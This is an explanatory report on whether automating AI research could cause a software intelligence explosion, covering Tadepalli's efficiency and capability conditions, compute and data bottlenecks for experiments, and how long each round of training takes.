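Suppose the company has 10,000 AI researchers that can do 90% of the tasks. Giving it 100 times as much AI labour less than doubles its output, because people still have to do the other 10%. Enabling the AI to do 99% of the tasks instead doesn't quite double output either, because the company then has too little AI labour for all the work AI could do. Making both changes raises output about 90-fold.

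### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli builds this pattern into the growth equation behind r. He defines capability as the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency as the amount of research AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute (the computation used to run trained models).

Tadepalli uses "efficiency" and "capability" in slightly unusual senses. An AI that starts writing better code at the same cost counts as more efficient. It counts as more capable only when it can do a task it could not do before.

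He keeps the equation's exponents, λ for how well research divides among workers and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

A is again software quality, but R is the combined research of people and AI. Better software affects R in two ways. It increases the amount of AI labour a fixed stock of chips can supply, in proportion to A^η (eta), and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, in proportion to 1/A^μ (mu).

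The proof relies on the fact that R can never exceed either of two limits:

- **Total labour:** L + X, because the company cannot do more work than its people and its AI supply between them.
- **The human bottleneck:** L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. This is the output that the company would reach with unlimited AI labour.

Suppose AI's efficiency improves quickly but its capability does not. AI labour becomes abundant, but the work that still needs humans limits how fast research can go. If that limit rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress slows down no matter how much AI labour there is. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowly determine the overall pace.

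If capability improves quickly and efficiency does not, AI can attempt more and more tasks, but they all have to share the same chips. The total workforce hardly grows, while each new idea requires more work than the last. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because both add researchers.

In the long run, he shows, research grows as fast as the slower of the two limits. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if both of these conditions hold:

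efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Efficiency returns and capability returns are both defined like r, per doubling of cumulative research. Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the human bottleneck doubles. Very high returns of one kind cannot make up for low returns of the other.

In this model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so the result does not require full automation. Acceleration depends on how fast that share shrinks, and researchers can try to estimate that rate from AI progress so far.

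### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. He assumes a model can do every task up to its time horizon and no longer ones. He then measures its capability as the share of research hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

He also assumes that the hours in long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the work that people still do. He estimates this fraction at about 60%, based on tasks that METR has timed skilled people doing.

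METR found that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion would not have, so Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software. At that rate, software progress alone would shrink the share of work left to people about 3.2-fold a year. A share of 20% would fall to about 6% after one year and 2% after two.

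To get the capability returns, he compares this rate with the growth of research staff:

1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ÷ ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 1.31 measures how quickly research hours decline as tasks get longer, and 0.61 is his elasticity of substitution. The 1.93 and 0.86 are continuously compounded annual growth rates for time horizons and research staff. Without rounding, the result is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research would raise the human bottleneck about 11-fold, far more than the doubling that steady progress requires.

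The estimate of task lengths is shaky. It relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. The last research tasks to be automated might take weeks or months. METR also says its tasks have clearer goals and are easier to score than real work. If Tadepalli had fitted the distribution to all tasks over one hour, 1.31 would have dropped to 0.52, and the capability returns would have dropped to about 1.4. Keeping 1.31 but assuming fixed proportions between tasks also gives returns of about 1.4. With both changes, the returns would be about 0.5, which is too low for acceleration.

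The efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold. They are simply Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07.

### What the 49% means

To allow for uncertainty in these figures, Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of six inputs. The 95% interval for the capability returns ran from 0.60 to 8.22. The simulations divided as follows:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
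| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 49% is the share of input combinations that met both conditions, and Tadepalli says that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He drew the inputs from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. For instance, he gave every elasticity of substitution from 0 to 0.83 the same weight because no measurement favoured one value. The data also describe past AI development, which may differ from development in which AI does most of the work.

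The result is close to half mainly because the central estimate for efficiency is close to the threshold of 1. About half of the simulated values therefore fall on each side of it, whether the uncertainty is large or small.

Different sources could easily change the figure. One of the four efficiency estimates that Tadepalli averages is the 2.6-fold gain left over in Gundlach's study, which is only about 9% a year and largely excludes gains from better data. Dropping it would raise the efficiency returns to about 1.26. If the uncertainty stayed about the same, the efficiency condition would hold in roughly 70% of simulations instead of 56%.

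A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one.

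Even when returns are above the threshold of 1, progress can accelerate very slowly. With returns of 1.07, a 1% increase in cumulative research raises the growth rate of software by only 0.07%. Cumulative research would have to grow about 20,000-fold to double the pace of progress, which would take more than eight years starting from today's pace. The simulations' 95% interval for the lower of the two returns extends up to 2.21. With returns that high, the pace would double before cumulative research did. The speed of takeoff therefore depends more on how far above 1 the returns are than on whether progress accelerates at all.

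Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should concentrate on slowing efficiency gains. At his central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. But if these returns were actually 2, they would have to fall by half.

His model also leaves out the need for computation to run experiments, which could make acceleration harder. It counts research taste better than any person's as just another efficiency gain, although the fastest takeoffs in the AI Futures Model depend on it. Nor does it cover full automation, which would remove the human bottleneck.

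### The strength of the feedback loop today

Tadepalli's conditions describe the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They model how much algorithmic progress improves AI, how much the improved AI adds to research effort, and how much that effort improves algorithms.

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and progress accelerates by itself if

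return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues take the return to research, r, to be about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In Epoch's data, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

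There is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort increases with capability, but we can calculate the increase the loop would need. With r at 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the capability score, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15%, compounded continuously. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

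Their estimate of the actual response starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown then that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency multiplies research effort by only 1.5, and the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

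Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Faster engineering also adds less to research as a whole, because research needs chips as well as labour. Both points suggest that the average response was below 9%.

But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent response would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

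The threshold also depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, it would be only about 8% per point, so 9% would be enough. The comparison is rough because Ho and Whitfill count only researchers as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count chips. Still, the evidence is too imprecise to rely on the gap between 9% and 15%.

A weak feedback loop today is also consistent with Tadepalli's central estimates, which are both above 1. Doubling AI's research labour adds little to the total while AI supplies only a small part of it, but adds more once AI supplies most of it.

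### An acceleration limited to AI research

The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, not at medicine, law or running a business. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into AI research, from broad capabilities, which affect the economy. An acceleration in narrow capabilities might also cover much of mathematics and programming, where answers are relatively easy to check.

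Broad capabilities would accelerate only if better algorithms kept improving them too. Suppose algorithmic efficiency started to grow three times as fast, but each gain improved broad capabilities only a fifth as much as before. Broad capabilities would then improve at three-fifths of their old pace, even as AI research accelerated. This could happen if they depended on data that AI research could not supply.

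Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. In that case, AI could become far better than people at AI research while the economy changed at an ordinary pace.

A narrow acceleration might broaden. While improving its benchmark results, a system might discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm could quickly improve broad capabilities as well.

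### Temporary growth spurts

AI might speed up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computation for that process to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. If AI cuts it to a hundredth, training becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, and efficiency can never more than double this way. Progress would stall unless AI also began to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

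A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. For example, if the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip are already 50% efficient, they can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as running existing models more efficiently, and less with new architectures. That would be a serious limitation if architectures remained the largest source of progress, as Gundlach and colleagues found they were from 2012 to 2023. But running models more efficiently would lower their running costs, as Tadepalli's efficiency condition requires. A burst of such improvements could add a great deal of AI labour before it ended.

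Some evidence suggests that agents run out of easy improvements quickly. In July 2026, METR published measurements from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors initially cost more, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but the returns to further spending on them fell much more slowly.

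Cunningham has compared this to picking apples. Once the pickers have taken every apple within reach, more pickers of the same height do not help. In Tadepalli's terms, greater efficiency is like having more pickers, and greater capability is like having taller ones. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, and a better model might keep finding improvements for longer.

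### When automation spreads to hardware research

The analysis so far has held the number of chips fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) includes research on chips and the rest of the economy. In its model, discoveries in one field make research in other fields more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

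In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their paper, the same four economists calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Hardware research has an unusually large effect because its returns have diminished much less than those in other fields. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

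These thresholds are so low partly because the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. At that value, enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour, so human labour is never a bottleneck. The paper's most dramatic simulation also leaves out bottlenecks. In it, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years.

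With a lower elasticity, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth gradually slows. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes this argument for the whole economy and calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links".

Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but show that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. As AI labour becomes abundant in the tasks already automated, automating more tasks lets the extra labour do useful work elsewhere.

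For software alone, Tadepalli's capability condition requires the share of work left to people to shrink by about 28% a year, assuming his central elasticity of 0.61 and research effort growing at its recent rate. He estimates that software progress has been shrinking it by about 69% a year.

If hardware research also has to speed up, the result is not a software intelligence explosion, and waiting for new chips may keep the takeoff from being fast. Davidson and colleagues also warn that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, output could take many decades to reach the extreme levels that "explosive" suggests.

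## Whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the acceleration

Even an AI that could do every research task would need chips to test its ideas. Researchers usually can't predict whether a new training method will help, so they train one model with it and one without, and compare them. A company with a million automated researchers but only enough chips for a few hundred experiments might have nothing useful for most of them to do.

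AI companies already spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than the final training runs of the models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to those final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies with far smaller budgets. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and training unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the computation performed than of the spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

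The figures show that companies value experiments, but they don't measure how much progress companies would lose if each researcher could run fewer. This matters more as research is automated, because AI systems that do research need chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

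### A hundred times more researchers

Everything depends on how well research labour can replace experiments. The last section used the elasticity of substitution (σ) for human and AI tasks. Here it applies to research labour (L) and experimental compute (K). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

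Suppose labour and compute both equal 1 today, and labour then grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and it rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

| Elasticity (σ) | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
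| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits how fast research can go, however many researchers are added. But the results for elasticities of 0.83 and 1 are fairly similar for the first hundredfold increase in researchers, and differ greatly only beyond that.

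The elasticity also changes what r has to be. In terms of the growth equation used earlier, progress accelerates without limit under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in the formula must be above 1.
- If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

Hardly anyone expects ideas to get easier to find. If they did, even a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion.

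Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research, which leaves labour a weight of one-third. Even in the middle case, where the elasticity is 1, r would then have to be above 3. Their central estimates of r are all lower, and the highest is 1.89.

Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software-driven acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought was unsure where the tenfold figure came from, but the growth equation gives something close to it. If research effort can't rise above M times today's level, software can improve by a factor of M^r before the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows progress to today's pace. With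 a ceiling of 5 and the r of 1.39 from Chan and colleagues' example, software improves about 9.5-fold.

The same equation implies that, with unlimited labour from the first day and no loss from dividing work among more people, the 9.5-fold improvement would take about seven months, compared with 15 months at today's pace. With a ceiling of 32, software would improve about 120-fold in nine months instead of 31 months. So a fast takeoff could still happen even if a shortage of compute prevented a self-sustaining acceleration, if the ceiling is high enough.

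### What AI companies' choices suggest

Manufacturing is very different from AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate using data from AI companies. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, as far as compute can do the job instead. For such a company,

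ln(compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 would use 1.4 times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would use six times as much.

That higher figure is Whitfill and Wu's main estimate. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and companies increased compute per employee by more than the change in prices. On this evidence, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a software intelligence explosion could continue despite a shortage of chips.

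However, this treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models that a company is trying to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. What counts is then the number of such experiments the company can afford:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

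Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If they can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000.

The result reversed, with an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Training runs had grown so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

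Poor data make it hard to choose between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, because they mainly compare each company with itself. But assuming a constant ratio also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. They were trying to measure how companies replace those experiments, and they acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

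The first estimate is also uncertain. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowered it to 1.49, with a margin of error wide enough to include values below 1. Calculating the price of compute differently lowered it to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 and implies a ceiling, though a high one of around 300 in the formula above. Whitfill and Wu nonetheless call the results of these checks qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

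Compute per researcher has grown by orders of magnitude, which is a separate reason to doubt that raw compute and labour are strong complements. If they were, additional chips would have become nearly worthless without more people to use them, and companies would be unlikely to have kept buying them for research. This doesn't count against the near-frontier version of the claim, in which larger training runs use up the extra compute.

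### Why better algorithms may not help

Better algorithms might end the shortage by themselves, because if training becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments.

Suppose a company's research chips can run 100 experiments a month, each with 1% of the compute of its largest training run. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the same experiments would need a tenth of the compute, so the chips could run 1,000 a month. But the company's next big model will have ten times as much effective compute as the last. If researchers learn something useful only from experiments with 1% of the new model's effective compute, the chips can still run only 100 a month, because the gain in efficiency increases the effective compute of the experiments and the new model by the same factor.

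The company could use the whole gain to run more experiments at the old level instead of training a stronger model. Training its AI researchers would then take less computing power, but they would be no more capable.

In this version, the number of useful experiments can grow on a fixed supply of chips only if x grows. If researchers could use experiments at 0.1% of the largest run instead of 1%, they could run ten times as many. The disagreement about compute is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments.

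### Do important ideas need large experiments?

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the biggest algorithmic advances depend on a lot of compute. Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed the history of language models and separated methods that help at any scale from methods that help only with a lot of compute. They also tested several on a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three methods that help at any scale, including FlashAttention, together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. Multi-query attention gave no gain in training at that size, because it saves memory, which matters only in larger models. Josephson credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale and attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to methods that depend on compute.

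His experiments used only one model size, so they can't show how these gains change with scale. He also relied on published work to classify the methods. The transformer fits his argument less well than it seems to, because its advantage already appeared in the very small networks that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

Even if small experiments reveal a good idea, the need for large training runs to benefit from it could slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme model in which better algorithms improve AI only up to a level set by training compute. Once AI reached that level, better methods invented by automated researchers wouldn't help until the company had more chips. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods that depend on more compute because compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply.

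Comparing companies gives another sort of evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Companies with less compute have a strong incentive to use it efficiently, and some do. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, for a version of Llama 3.1. But the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute. Epoch AI doubts that talent and efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

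This is weak evidence about automated research. The richest companies can also hire the best people, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The relevant test would be a company with a hundred times its rivals' research labour and a tenth of their chips, and no such company has existed yet.

### Ways around a shortage

The most important idea for getting around a shortage of computing power is to run smaller experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was predicting how one method would scale. Choosing between methods is harder, because a method that looks slightly worse in small models may improve faster with size.

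Forethought also notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck, though it is weaker because Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress may come from applying old ideas at larger scales rather than from new ideas. Josephson also replies that leading companies can now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips for a small experiment, which may be enough to reveal a method that helps only at scale.

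Reducing the computing power each experiment needs is a more limited solution. Forethought imagines algorithms good enough to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. This would help a great deal with ideas that carry over from small models to large ones. Ideas that don't carry over would still have to be tested at the scale of frontier models, which keeps growing.

Automated researchers could also choose better experiments. They could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the answer is clear and study every result in depth. Estimates from factories leave out these gains because they cover adding workers, not improving workers' ability. Catching bugs and stopping early can save only the compute that companies now waste, so those gains are limited. Larger gains require the AI's research taste to keep improving, and whether it will is also the main uncertainty in the AI Futures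 Model.

Some improvements need few or no experiments. Better prompts and better software around a finished model, for example, take little compute to test. Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion needs only one route that avoids the bottleneck, and automated researchers would presumably look for it. But that route would have to keep producing improvements. Better prompts can't improve a fixed model forever, and reinforcement learning, which has contributed more, uses a lot of compute. Forethought also mentions a shift to designing AI systems by reasoning alone, without training. That would avoid the shortage, but nobody knows how to do it, and it would be a new paradigm rather than an acceleration of the present one.

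One argument holds that a shortage of computing power could not limit the acceleration even in principle, because unlimited AI labour could simulate any experiment by reasoning through the neural network's arithmetic. Forethought calls this a toy example. The argument fails for a company with a fixed supply of chips, because an AI uses far more computation to reason through the arithmetic than to run the network.

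Together, the replies cast doubt on whether the elasticity for AI research is as low as the manufacturing figure. That figure was weak evidence anyway, because economists usually estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, and automation could change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise their work to suit the labour and capital they have, which fast AI researchers might do in weeks.

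Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that compute limits progress little at first and much more later. This guess is based partly on its view that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, which comes from conversations with AI researchers rather than measurements. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. In an earlier report, it lowered its range for r from 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2 to allow for limited compute.

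### Trials that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that further analysis of old data will achieve little, and propose experiments instead. In one, researchers would receive randomly chosen compute budgets, and the experimenters would measure how much each researcher improved the software. A shortage of chips would not matter much if researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, but compute would be the main constraint if their progress fell close to a tenth.

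A trial that varies only compute can't fully measure the elasticity, because it doesn't show what extra labour adds. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both. They note that this is expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

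Doubling labour is probably too small a change to reveal the elasticity, though. In the formula above, it raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. A hundred times as much labour would double research effort in the first case and multiply it by ten in the second, which would be much easier to distinguish. AI labour makes such a trial possible, since a company can run 100 copies of a model far more easily than it can hire 100 teams.

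Tools for small trials now exist. *RSIGym* (2026) is an environment in which everything an AI agent does, from generating data to training models, draws on a fixed budget. An experimenter can change the budget without changing anything else. *TasteVal* (2026) tests the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. An AI system decides what to try and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming, and the whole project gets 40 hours of computing on a single top-end chip. Comparing the AI system's scores with those of human experts shows whether better judgement can get more out of a fixed amount of compute.

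Forty chip-hours is a tiny fraction of the compute used in a frontier training run, so neither tool can show whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill's other proposal addresses that question by having researchers find improvements using small training runs, then test them in much larger ones. If the best methods at small scale were also the best at large scale, companies could do most of their research with small training runs, and Whitfill and Wu's first estimate would be the better guide. If the ranking changed with scale, their second estimate would be better. The most informative version of this test requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a handful of companies have.

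### Data as a bottleneck

Data could limit progress in the same way as compute. If a model needs examples that only people or the physical world can supply, and that supply stays fixed, better algorithms and more automated researchers will help less and less.

Companies' spending suggests that training data matter a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice problems and simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Models can generate some data themselves. DistilBERT, an early example, learned from a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute. But a company needs the larger model first, so this method helps others catch up more than it advances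 the best models.

Cunningham and colleagues think post-training data might be easier to expand than filtered internet text, because AI systems could design practice problems, at least where a program can check the answers. They also cite a 2024 analysis which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If that is right, the data shortage would ease as algorithms improved.

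Ho and Whitfill's third proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better data. They say a large share might make them less confident in an explosion. Patel and Han have since run a test of this kind on small models and found that data contributed more than training recipes did. Even so, progress could still accelerate if automated researchers can produce the next improvements in data by filtering text and writing practice problems, but it would have to wait if those improvements require years of recorded human work or experiments in the physical world.

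## How fast each round of improvement can be

Even with plenty of chips and data, an AI company has to wait for each round of improvement to finish. Researchers find a better method, the company trains a new AI with it, and the new AI joins the research. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and the ones it leads to.

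### What smooth equations leave out

The growth equation behind r contains no generation time. When AI does all the research, the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where A is software quality and c is a constant. Ord writes the power of A as r, but it is not the returns to research, which are λ/β, so it is simply "the exponent" here. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, when λ equals β, but they usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.5 and the returns to research are 1.39, the exponent is 1.14.

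With an exponent above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. This happens because, in the equation, every improvement immediately speeds up research. Real feedback loops move in steps. In Ord's example, a microphone is 30 metres from its own loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes this well because the steps are so short. It describes AI research less well if a step takes months and software in the equation doubles every few days.

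Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. The practical question is how long the equation stays accurate before the date when it gives infinite capability.

### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Ord replaces the smooth equation with two lists of numbers, the AI's capability after each round and the time each round takes. He proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

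- The times of all the rounds, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every limit.

If the times taken by successive rounds have no finite total, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the times have a finite total, infinitely many rounds finish within that total time, and capability that grows without limit over the rounds will have passed every level by the end of it.

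The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster. Each time computers double in speed, the AI researchers running on them also double in speed, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and after four years the computers are infinitely fast.

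Now suppose instead that every round takes three months, but each new AI's capability is the square of the last one's. Starting from 2, capability grows like this:

| Months | Capability | Doublings in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 2 |
| 9 | 256 | 4 |
| 12 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 15 | 4.3 billion | 16 |

If each round takes three months and contains twice as many doublings of capability as the one before, the average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to under six days in the fifth. Capability eventually overtakes any exponential, but it is still finite on every date.

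Shrinking doubling times are therefore not enough to show that a singularity is coming. Ord makes the related point that if progress grows by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it accelerates but never reaches infinity.

The size of each gain matters much less than how quickly the rounds get shorter. Adding a single unit of capability per round is enough to produce a singularity if the rounds shorten fast enough. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so even enormous gains per round would not produce one.

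Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out a singularity, so the theorem is of limited use for predicting speed. A minimum of one second would allow more than 30 million rounds a year, while one of three months would allow four. Forecasting takeoff requires knowing how long each round of AI research takes.

### How long training takes

Full training runs are probably the slowest regular part of the loop. Chan and colleagues say that these runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much they would limit an intelligence explosion.

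Epoch AI found that training runs for leading language models have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Longer runs get more computation out of the same chips. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older methods and hardware, and Epoch AI estimates that a company planning a run of more than about 8.6 months would do better to start later.

A little calculus reproduces that figure. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and its methods and chips together improve at a continuously compounded rate g. A run that lasts L years gets L years of computation from the chips, but its methods and chips are L years old by the end. The result is proportional to

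L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is about 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

Faster software progress would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their training runs. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a run would fall to about one month. A one-month run would use about an eighth as much computation, but it would start with much better methods.

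### Spending efficiency on shorter runs

An AI company can also shorten a training run without making the resulting model worse. In its report on automating AI research, Forethought gives the example of a two-month run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. The AI company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. If it did this after every gain, runs would keep getting shorter.

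Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. It guesses that, without retraining, software has to double roughly five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, training also has to become twice as fast. That takes a sixth doubling, which doesn't improve the AI itself, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. This fits Forethought's later simulation, in which allowing for retraining hardly changed the results.

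Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. In Chan and colleagues' example, software must double about 2.6 times before its pace of progress doubles, so an extra doubling would make the acceleration take about 40% longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it.

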